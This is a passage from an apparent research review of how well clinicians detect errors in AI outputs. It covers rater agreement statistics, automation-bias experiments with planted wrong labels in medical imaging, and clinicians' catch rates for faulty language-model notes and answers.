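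When errors are rare, a handful of cases can determine kappa. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, raters scored 110 chatbot answers to patients' questions about vascular disease and surgery. On each of the study's two clinical rubrics, the raters agreed exactly on all but two answers (98.2%). Weighted kappa, which penalizes near misses less than large differences, was 0.491, with a confidence interval from −0.019 to 1.000. The data were compatible with anything from chance to perfect agreement because nearly all the answers received the same score.

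Some researchers prefer a coefficient by the statistician Gwet, which assumes much less chance agreement when one answer dominates. For the table above, its simplest form gives about 0.89 instead of 0.11. Cornelisse and colleagues chose a version for graded marks because it is less sensitive to such imbalance, and obtained values between 0.49 and 0.80 for OMNI. In a study of oversight, 0.89 would be far too reassuring, because the two doctors agreed on only one error out of 11. Publishing the full table is safest, because it lets readers see how far the raters agreed on the errors themselves.

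For marks on a scale, researchers often report an intraclass correlation instead. This is the share of the variation in marks that reflects real differences between outputs rather than differences between raters, and 1 is the best possible value. It can vary widely between items in the same instrument. In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity of large language model–generated versus physician-authored informed-consent*, three raters marked 140 consent texts on 13 items, and the reliability of their average mark ranged from 0.53 to 0.98. Four items fell below the study's threshold of 0.70, which a single figure for the whole instrument would have hidden.

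Averaging scores from more raters makes the result more reliable. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters scored 252 answers about diabetic kidney disease. For accuracy, reliability was 0.647 for one rater and 0.902 for the average of all five. For empathy, the figures were 0.552 and 0.860. An average of five is reliable enough to compare chatbots, but in a clinic one doctor usually reads each output, and that doctor's judgment is no more reliable than a single rater's.

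### Training the raters

In the review by Yang and colleagues, some researchers attributed inconsistent ratings to too little rater training. Yang and colleagues recommend defining every score level, giving example answers for each, and having raters practise before the formal evaluation.

Some teams already do much of this. Asgari and colleagues first taught their doctors individually. When the group grew, they switched to a short online course and admitted only doctors who correctly answered the questionnaire at the end. For *Cross-platform evaluation of LLM-generated educational texts on cardiac myxoma*, a study of texts about a heart tumour, two trained raters wrote detailed criteria with examples of how to decide, tried them out on 30 texts, and then finalised them.

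Raters can also drift, applying the criteria differently over time. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* describes a check for this. Six mental-health clinicians with eight to 21 years of experience completed training and calibration, and then three of them rated each of 90 chatbot conversations. The researchers recalculated agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the raters general feedback.

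There seems to be little direct evidence of how much any of this helps. Neither Asgari and colleagues nor Cornelisse and colleagues compared agreement before and after training. Of the 15 assessors who used OMNI, 13 said that an introductory meeting with worked examples was helpful, but this doesn't show that they agreed more afterwards. A proper test would have raters score one set of outputs before training and a comparable set afterwards, and would compare them with a group that received no training.

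Higher agreement would not prove that the ratings had become more accurate, either. If the training materials present a missing smoking history as a minor omission, every rater will learn to grade it as minor, even for a patient with a shadow on the lung. Practice sets with planted errors would help, because the trainers would know which errors the raters should find.

### Scoring an output and noticing an error

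Clinicians who score outputs for a study work under much better conditions than those who sign them off in practice. The doctors in the study by Asgari and colleagues knew that their job was to find errors. They received £5 per note, had the matching passages highlighted, and had a second doctor reading the same note. A doctor at sign-off has patients waiting, no highlighting and no particular reason to suspect any given sentence. Study scores can therefore show how many errors the outputs contain, but not how many a busy clinician will catch.

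To find out which errors clinicians catch, raters have to score both the AI draft and the version the clinician signed. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports such a comparison from a trial in a children's emergency department. Although doctors edited 48 of 58 AI drafts before signing them, they corrected only six of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27%). They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%). Yesil's explanation is that doctors easily spot a claim with no support in the chart but skim past a plausible expansion of medical shorthand. The trial's raters judged that none of the discrepancies left in the final records was seriously consequential.

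The number of edits would have been a poor measure of oversight in this trial, because edits include changes of wording and can include false overrides. A single catch rate would have been little better. The combined rate for the two kinds of error is 55%, which doesn't describe either kind, and only sorting the errors into categories showed where the doctors' attention failed.

Rubrics such as OMNI measure the quality of the output, not the skill of the person reviewing it. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, argues that no validated instrument yet measures whether clinicians can critically appraise AI output, and that the best-known questionnaire on digital health skills measures how competent people feel rather than what they can do. To find out whether a course has made doctors better reviewers, evaluators therefore have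 to give them outputs with known errors and count how many of those errors they find.

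## Experiments with wrong image readings, scores and classifications

To measure how clinicians respond to wrong AI output, researchers often introduce errors deliberately. They take cases with known answers, such as X-rays that experts have classified, and show participants a correct label on some and a wrong label on others, usually without revealing that the researchers chose the labels.

### Why researchers plant errors

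In ordinary care, it is hard to tell how a wrong AI output affects a clinician's judgment, because the clinician might have got the case wrong without it. To study this, researchers plant errors in the AI's output. In the cleanest design, they randomly assign participants to see a case with a correct label, a wrong label or no label. Apart from chance, the groups then differ only in the label, so any consistent difference in their decisions must come from it. In a simpler design, the same people judge the same cases first without the AI and then with it.

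*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much the comparison without AI matters. In this experiment, 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students classified 21 photographs of eardrums as normal, acutely infected or filled with fluid. They then saw the same photographs with invented AI scores, which pointed to the wrong diagnosis in three cases. With the scores, participants were right 83% of the time when the scores were right and 25% when the scores were wrong.

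That gap of 58 points overstates the harm from the wrong advice, because even without advice, participants had done worse on the three photographs later shown with a wrong diagnosis (41%) than on the other 18 (67%). The wrong advice lowered accuracy by 16 points, and the correct advice raised it by 16. Since most of the advice was correct, overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%.

### How strongly wrong output influences decisions

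In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) considers a 2023 mammography experiment the clearest estimate of automation bias. For that experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide on the next step in care. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

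When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 19.8% of the mammograms, moderately experienced ones for 24.8% and very experienced ones for 45.5%. The very experienced group had only five members, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggested category that was too high, an error that can send a healthy woman for further tests.

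These percentages may understate how often radiologists caught the errors, because a radiologist who rejects the suggested category can still choose another wrong one. The inexperienced group therefore caught at least 19.8% of the errors. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged they had not tested the radiologists without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult, like the three eardrums. Difficulty probably doesn't explain a gap of 60 points, but nobody can say how much of it the suggestions caused.

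*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) did include a baseline without AI. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Their accuracy was 73.0% in the two cases they judged without AI.

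Six further cases came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as very likely in patients aged 80 or older. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points over the baseline, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5). This drop is much smaller than the gap in the mammography experiment, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because Jabbour and colleagues compared accuracy with an unaided baseline, whereas Dratsch and colleagues compared cases with wrong advice to cases with correct advice.

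Half of the participants also received a heatmap that explained each prediction by colouring the parts of the X-ray on which the model had relied most. US regulators had asked developers to make their models' logic transparent so that clinicians could review it. The biased models' heatmaps should have been easy to fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that coloured areas outside the lungs, on features such as bone density that reveal a patient's age but not pneumonia. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

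The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. That improvement could be due to chance, as its confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Explanations may therefore have helped modestly, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have fully offset the loss from the bias. One reason may be that many participants did not know what to look for. Two thirds were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* on the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope.

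AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to mark an abnormality, rather than by giving false information as in the experiments above. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. The AI encouraged errors of omission on cancers that it had failed to mark. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers (the share they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. With the AI, they also looked at those cases less often and for a shorter time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

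Clinicians defer to incorrect advice from people as well as from AI. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice but attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Whether clinicians notice that a system is failing

An AI system that worked well when a hospital bought it can deteriorate, for instance because of a technical fault or a change in the patient population. Schlicker and colleagues simulated such a decline in their heart-sound experiment, which they ran between October 2023 and May 2024 and published in November 2026. Forty-eight participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI label. The researchers call all the participants physicians, but 18 (37.5%) were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in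 specialist training, and only 11 were experienced doctors.

The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, they had set the labels so that the system got worse in each block of ten sounds:

| Block | AI labels correct | Normal sounds labelled abnormal | Abnormal sounds labelled normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 |
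| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 |

Participants could also see a graph of each sound. In the fourth block, the researchers paired every sound with the graph of a different recording, as an additional sign that something was badly wrong.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All ten labels in the last block were wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants could be right only by rejecting the label, and their accuracy in that block is also their catch rate. A catch rate of 58% is poor, since guessing at random would catch 50% of the errors on average.

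In the first block, when the AI was at its best, participants made its results worse by overriding correct labels. They averaged about 1.9 mistakes in ten sounds, although the AI had made only one. Even if everybody had missed that error, the remaining 0.9 mistakes must have been false overrides, affecting at least 9% of the nine correct labels.

Half of the participants worked under cognitive forcing, meaning they had to record their own answer before they saw the label and could then revise it. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that this would help participants reject wrong labels, but there is no sign that it did. In the last block, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the label first. Judging by the published spread of the scores, the 13-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is weak evidence that cognitive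 forcing does harm.

The answers that participants gave before seeing the AI's label did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so neither fatigue nor the mismatched graphs seem to have made the task much harder. In the last block, however, the final answers were less accurate than the first ones. Since every label was wrong, participants must have given up correct answers to agree with the AI more often than they moved away from it.

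Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants began to doubt themselves before they doubted the system. As the AI got worse, participants' confidence in their first answers declined, even though those answers were as good as before. Their trust in the AI declined more slowly. Somebody who has read that a system is 96% accurate may reasonably conclude, after several disagreements, that their own hearing is at fault.

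Afterwards, although the AI had just been wrong ten times in a row, six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said it had. A hospital that expects its doctors to report a failing system would have heard from very few of them.

The experiment has limits. All participants went through the blocks in the same order. Reliability collapsed within 40 cases, whereas a real fault might be subtler or come and go. The researchers also can't separate the effect of the wrong labels in the last block from that of the mismatched graphs.

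### Experience and confidence

Experienced clinicians usually do better than less experienced ones when the AI is wrong, but this may be because they know more, not because they are harder to influence. To tell which, researchers need to measure how well each group does without AI. Hedman and colleagues did this, as did Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. Kim and colleagues used real AI errors, selecting ten brain scans on which a commercial product had marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) and ten that it had read correctly. Nine radiologists read all 20 scans with and without the product's marks, at least four weeks apart.

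| Study and measure | Group | Without AI | With wrong AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedman and colleagues: correct diagnosis | Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| | Doctors, up to 5 years' experience | 40% | 24% |
| | Doctors, 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% |
| | Doctors, 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |
| Kim and colleagues: artery rated "certainly" free of an aneurysm | Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| | Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
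| | Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

In the eardrum experiment, wrong advice lowered the most experienced doctors' accuracy by 20 points, slightly more than any other group's. They were still the most accurate with wrong advice because they had started from a higher level. The same could be true of the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. But experience did seem to protect against wrong advice in the brain-scan experiment. All three groups judged the arteries about equally well without AI, and only the very experienced were not swayed by the false marks, though each group had just three members. In the heart-sound experiment, where few participants had much experience, experience made no difference.

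Inexperienced readers can also benefit the most from the software. In the study by Kim and colleagues, these readers found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. But they also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 false marks they assessed, compared with nine when they read the same arteries without marks.

Clinicians do not seem to feel less sure when the AI misleads them, so they may not know when to ask a colleague. When wrong advice lowered accuracy on the three eardrum photographs from 41% to 25%, average confidence stayed at 3.2 on a six-point scale.

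*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found signs that confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy. Twenty-one clinicians each assessed four children's records for autism, two with software that highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis, and two without. They tended to be more confident with the software, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). They were right in 57% of cases with it and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trainees were never right when the software was wrong, but the published percentages imply that they made only four decisions with a wrong suggestion.

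A study with a real product and no planted errors also found that AI affects confidence more often than decisions. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten radiology residents read mammograms, then reassess them with AI output four weeks later. The residents changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings and changed only their confidence in another 14.6%. Across all readings, confidence rose more often than it fell. Agreement with experts improved modestly, so some of the added confidence was probably justified. But no group reread the mammograms without AI, so some of it may have come from taking a second look.

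### How far the results apply to practice

It is well established that wrong AI advice lowers clinicians' performance. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants, in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Incorrect advice reduced performance in nine of the ten studies that tested this, although clinicians generally accepted wrong recommendations less often than correct ones. However, 12 of the studies used a simulated AI, only two took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed clinicians' decisions over time. There are four main reasons to doubt that the effect is the same size in clinical practice.

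**Errors are too frequent.** The AI was wrong in 30% of the test cases in the mammography experiment and in half of the heart sounds overall. Sánchez considers 30% far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. This matters more for some measures than for others. After wrong advice, participants in the eardrum experiment abandoned 174 correct answers. That is only 3% of all their answers, and the share would shrink if the AI were wrong less often. But it is 54% of the 322 correct answers that the AI contradicted, and there is no reason to expect this share to shrink. Rarer errors may even increase it, because people check less carefully when they rarely find errors. The AI may not have caused all 174 changes, since participants also switched from a wrong answer to the correct one 44 times when the advice was wrong.

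The results of Jabbour and colleagues allow a rough estimate of when an AI does more harm than good. If the standard model adds 2.9 points and a biased one subtracts 11.3, the two effects cancel out when about 20% of predictions are biased. Below that share, clinicians would do better on average with the AI than without it, although the patients whom the bias affects, such as those over 80, would still be worse off.

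A sepsis model adopted by hundreds of US hospitals missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false, according to an independent evaluation cited by Sánchez. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) trained an AI for *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of 94 radiographers and students. The AI did well on its original test images but was right about only 12 of 21 examinations from a hospital. Its feedback generally improved participants' accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong.

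**The AI is often simulated.** An invented error may be cruder than a real one, and so easier to catch, or it may be one that no real product would make. Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that simulation does not fully explain why readers are misled, because the errors that misled their inexperienced readers came from software in routine use. However, the researchers chose the scans so that half contained such an error, and they first showed the readers five correct examples to build trust.

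**Clinical context is missing.** A doctor who listens to a heart on a ward can also examine the patient, read the history and order an ultrasound scan, which should make some wrong outputs easier to recognise. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong outputs did harm even though participants had the examination findings and laboratory results. But those participants could not question the patient or wait to see how the illness developed, and they knew that no patient would suffer from a careless answer.

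**The experiments also lack time pressure**, so clinicians may oversee AI less well in real work than these results suggest. In an editorial on the study by Jabbour and colleagues, quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, Rohan Khera of Yale University and co-authors wrote that errors from automation bias are "likely to be further compounded by the usual time pressures".

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI estimates. In both rounds, the experts had limited time for half of the images. Wrong AI estimates overturned correct initial ones at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, and the experts gave more weight to the AI's estimates when they had to hurry.

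Time pressure also made the experts less accurate when they worked alone, and the AI made up for part of that loss. Busy clinicians may therefore need accurate AI advice more than usual, but they may also be less able to reject advice that is wrong.

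## Experiments with wrong text from language models

In the experiments with images and scores, the AI usually made one claim about each case, which the clinician accepted or rejected. A language model writes whole paragraphs. The notes that Asgari and colleagues studied averaged 29 sentences, and a doctor who signs such a note vouches for every sentence.

### Why text is harder to check than a label

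Checking many statements takes time. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Longer texts also give a reviewer more chances to introduce errors. If a doctor wrongly changed 1% of correct sentences, the chance of introducing at least one error into an error-free note of 29 sentences would be about 25%.

According to the same review, human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors were probably easier to see than a language model's, because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, whereas a detail the model invents usually fits the rest of the note.

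When the text answers a clinical question, a reader has to check the reasoning as well as the facts. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, divides this check into three steps. The physician first confirms that the cited sources exist and contain what the answer attributes to them. The physician then checks whether the model has interpreted them properly, including their limitations and any conflicting findings, and finally judges whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. The first step is simple, but a conclusion can be wrong even when every citation is genuine and each statement is defensible on its own. A physician who completes all three steps has more or less worked out the answer independently, so Ashoo asks how much work the AI has saved.

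Omissions leave no wrong sentence to question. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in AI scribes' notes. They tested whether AI reviewers, language models that compare a note with the transcript and flag problems, could find such gaps. The researchers took complete notes and made a second version of each with one fact removed, added or altered. They measured how often a reviewer gave the flawed version the lower score, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Eight reviewer designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

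Telling the reviewer to look for missing information hardly helped. One design with this instruction flagged 40% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note worked better. The best version of this procedure flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and 6% of the complete ones. It still failed when a fact missing from one section appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when the doctor's conclusion mentioned an examination finding that the examination section left out.

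Clinicians may be better at this than software because they were usually present at the consultation. A doctor could also follow the successful procedure by writing down the essential facts before opening the draft, though this would take up some of the time the draft was meant to save.

### Wrong answers and wrong explanations

*Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) tested whether trainee general practitioners at four centres in China could recognise faulty answers from OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. The model answered 386 questions from a Chinese specialist examination in general medicine and explained each answer, and senior doctors checked both parts. The answer and explanation were both sound in 299 cases. In another 13, the answer was right but the explanation contained a calculation error, a logical flaw or a clash with common sense. The other 74 answers were wrong. The study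 counted all 87 faulty outputs as hallucinations, a broader use of the word than in work on scribes.

The researchers analysed responses from 137 of the 142 trainees who completed the questionnaire. Their average age was 26, and about a third had never used AI. The trainees marked each output they saw as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and half of the outputs were faulty. They did this in group sessions meant to keep them from looking anything up.

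At the median, trainees accepted 86% of the sound outputs and 74% of the faulty ones. Their catch rate was therefore 26% and their false override rate 14%. Overall they were right 55% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The study also reports a measure from signal detection theory called *d*′:

*d*′ = *z*(share of sound outputs accepted) − *z*(share of faulty outputs accepted)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A *d*′ of 0 means that people can't tell sound outputs from faulty ones. A *d*′ of 1 could mean, for example, that they accept 69% of sound outputs and 31% of faulty ones. The trainees' *d*′ was 0.39.

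Such a reviewer would do more harm than good at the model's actual error rate of about 23% (87 of 386). Out of 1,000 outputs, the trainee would catch about 59 of the 225 faulty ones and wrongly reject about 108 of the 775 sound ones.

GPT-4o's accuracy was lowest on the section about clinical cases, at 57%, and the trainees were also worst at telling correct output from incorrect output there. Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure this overlap between model and human errors before adopting a model.

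The 26% mostly describes wrong answers, since only 13 of the 87 faulty outputs combined a right answer with a wrong explanation. A trainee who accepts an output of that kind makes the right decision about the current patient but may apply the false reasoning to the next one.

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly lowered their diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which errors inserted into ChatGPT's advice also impaired the performance of physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course.

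### Gains from correct advice and losses from wrong advice

Experienced doctors can benefit a lot from a language model and still give up correct answers because of it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Twenty of the physicians had at least ten years of experience after residency. The researchers built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. For this experiment, CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta.

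Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each one, they saw CORA's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported it, and could then change their own answer. The researchers planted no errors, so all the wrong advice came from the model. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse.

Chanda and colleagues measured reliance only in cases where it could change the result. When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, physicians switched to the correct answer 64.3% of the time (110 of 171). When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time (31 of 48). The published counts also make it possible to calculate accuracy for all 736 decisions:

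| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |
| Change | +16 points | −18 points |

Correct advice from CORA raised accuracy about as much as wrong advice lowered it, similar to the result of the experiment with eardrum photographs. Overall accuracy rose because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong.

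The physicians did better with CORA than without it, but CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, five percentage points more than the physicians who used it. Most of the difference came from under-reliance. In 61 decisions, a physician started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's correct one, whereas in only 17 decisions a physician gave up a correct answer when CORA was wrong.

These results don't show that dermatologists should copy CORA in a clinic, because the questions came from public question sets, which the model may have seen in training. The Llama 4 version of CORA was right only 62% of the time on open-ended questions about case reports published after its training.

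Physicians responded very differently depending on whether they thought that a source supported CORA's answer:

| Situation | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the correct answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the correct answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

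This comparison doesn't prove that the citations changed anybody's mind, because the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. A trial that showed some physicians the answer without citations would test whether the citations had an effect.

Even so, a source that appears to support an answer doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. Three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters considered a source supportive, and on 66% of the rest. That works out at 24 wrong answers, 11 of which had a supportive source. A doctor who accepted every answer with such a source would therefore miss nearly half of CORA's errors.

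Some apparent deference to AI is coincidence, because a doctor and a model can make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) estimates how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by GPT-4o. In about half of the consultations, an assistant that also ran on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it still generated suggestions, but the doctor couldn't see them.

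Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three guesses 74.6% of the time when they could see the assistant and 62.3% when they could not. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, their first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations with the suggestion visible and 38.8% with it hidden. Seeing the suggestion can therefore account for at most about 17 of the 55.8 percentage points, and that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

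The researchers chose difficult cases and did not let the doctors consult other sources, so the gain from the assistant might be smaller in ordinary practice. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, among its authors' affiliations.

### When editing makes a draft worse

A doctor who edits a draft can delete correct information along with the errors. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, looked for such deletions at a large hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand. An hour later, they edited AI drafts for the same cases. The drafts came from a version of Meta's small Llama 3 model that the team had trained on the hospital's notes. Three other physicians rated all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each was produced.

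| Average rating | Written by hand | AI draft before editing | AI draft after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited notes were better than the handwritten ones on every measure, and took a median of 32 seconds instead of 69.5. They were more concise than the raw drafts, but slightly less complete and less correct. Editing did not change usefulness overall. Usefulness rose in cases that the emergency physicians had managed alone and fell in cases that involved other specialists, perhaps because the physicians cut details that mattered to those specialists.

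These losses are small and uncertain. Raters saw each of the 50 drafts six times, once beside each physician's version, and may have begun to recognise the drafts. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, the losses in completeness and correctness were no longer significant. The raters also agreed poorly about correctness (intraclass correlation 0.39). The study is therefore modest evidence that editing can make a good draft worse.

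An audit of the 50 drafts found omissions in six cases and an invention in one, which described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians removed the invented passage, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. For the omissions, the researchers checked only the handwritten notes, 58% of which left out the same item. They took this as a sign that the missing details were unimportant, but it could also mean that the physicians would not have noticed the gap in a draft.

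Starting from an AI draft can also replace one type of error with another. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) had ten residents improve summaries of 100 hospital stays at NYU Langone Health in New York. Each stay had two summaries, one by the patient's own doctors and one by a tool that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The residents read the patient's record for ten minutes and then had three minutes to edit each summary, without knowing who or what had written it.

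Senior hospital doctors then compared the edited versions in 200 paired ratings. They found the AI-based summaries more complete. But in 52 ratings they judged that the physician-based version had less false or invented content, in 19 that the AI-based version did, and in 129 that there was no difference. Most of the differences were slight, and the senior doctors attributed many of the errors to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. Some of the model's errors remained even though the residents had changed almost a third of the AI text. The study can't show how many they removed, because the senior doctors rated only edited texts.

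### Catch rates compared

Readers catch far more errors in some kinds of text than in others. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, cites an experiment in which radiologists looked for errors that researchers had planted in 200 radiology reports, including omissions, insertions, misspellings and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, and less senior radiologists found 80.0%.

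| Study | Type of error | Readers | Model that made the error | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Integrating AI into clinical education* | Wrong examination answers or explanations | Trainee general practitioners | GPT-4o | 26% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Wrong answers about skin disease | Physicians in dermatology, mostly specialists | Llama-4 Scout | 34% (52% right before seeing the error) |
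| Cusacovich and colleagues | Wrong suggested diagnosis | Qualified family doctors | GPT-4o | 44% (61% avoided the same error when it was hidden) |
| Song and colleagues | One invented procedure in a note | Emergency physicians | Llama 3, 8B version | 5 of 6 readers |
| *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* | Mistakes planted in radiology reports | Radiologists | None | 80% to 89% |

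The studies define catching an error differently. The dermatologists had to reach the right answer, while the family doctors only had to give a first diagnosis other than the AI's wrong one, so their 44% would be lower under the dermatologists' rule.

Having something to compare the text with seems to matter more than alertness. The trainees and the radiologists were both asked to judge whether a text was correct, so alertness alone doesn't explain why the radiologists caught about three times as many errors. A confusion of left and right may contradict another line of the same report, and a splint that nobody ordered won't appear in the record. But to reject a wrong answer about treatment, a doctor has to know the right one or look it up. The children's emergency trial described earlier fits this explanation only partly, because doctors there missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations,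 which they could also have checked against the chart.

The table has no separate figure for omissions, even though they are the most common error in AI notes.

All the language models in these experiments are older than those in use at the end of 2026, and newer ones make fewer mistakes of this kind. In *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, raters checked 24 answers from each model and found factual inaccuracies in none from GPT-5.4 Thinking and one from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but nine from DeepSeek-V3.2. With a sample this small, a model that was wrong 10% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of making no errors.

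Better models will not automatically make the physicians who use them equally accurate. On the public dermatology questions, CORA was right 93% of the time when it ran on GPT-5. If physicians followed and rejected its advice at the same rates as they did with the Llama version, they would be right about 86% of the time, and the gap between them and the system would grow from five points to seven. They might learn to follow a better system more readily, which would close part of the gap, but they would probably also catch a smaller share of its remaining errors.

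## Trials of training clinicians to judge AI output

Training is an obvious response to the low catch rates in these experiments, but AI courses differ in what they teach. Some explain how models fail, for example that a language model can invent a plausible patient history. Others mainly warn clinicians how often a system is wrong. In practice sessions, clinicians review a mix of right and wrong outputs and then learn which errors they missed. Product training teaches them to operate one tool.

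Training clinicians to use a particular product can also matter for oversight. In the autism study by Leroy and colleagues, a slider set the confidence level required for the software to label a behaviour as relevant, and moving the slider could change the suggested diagnosis. About 90% of participants thought most people would learn the software very quickly, yet some found the slider confusing. A clinician who doesn't understand it may mistake the effect of a setting for a finding about the child.

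Any of these approaches can help clinicians catch more AI errors just by making them more suspicious, so a fair test of training also has to count how often they reject correct output.

### Planted errors after a 20-hour course

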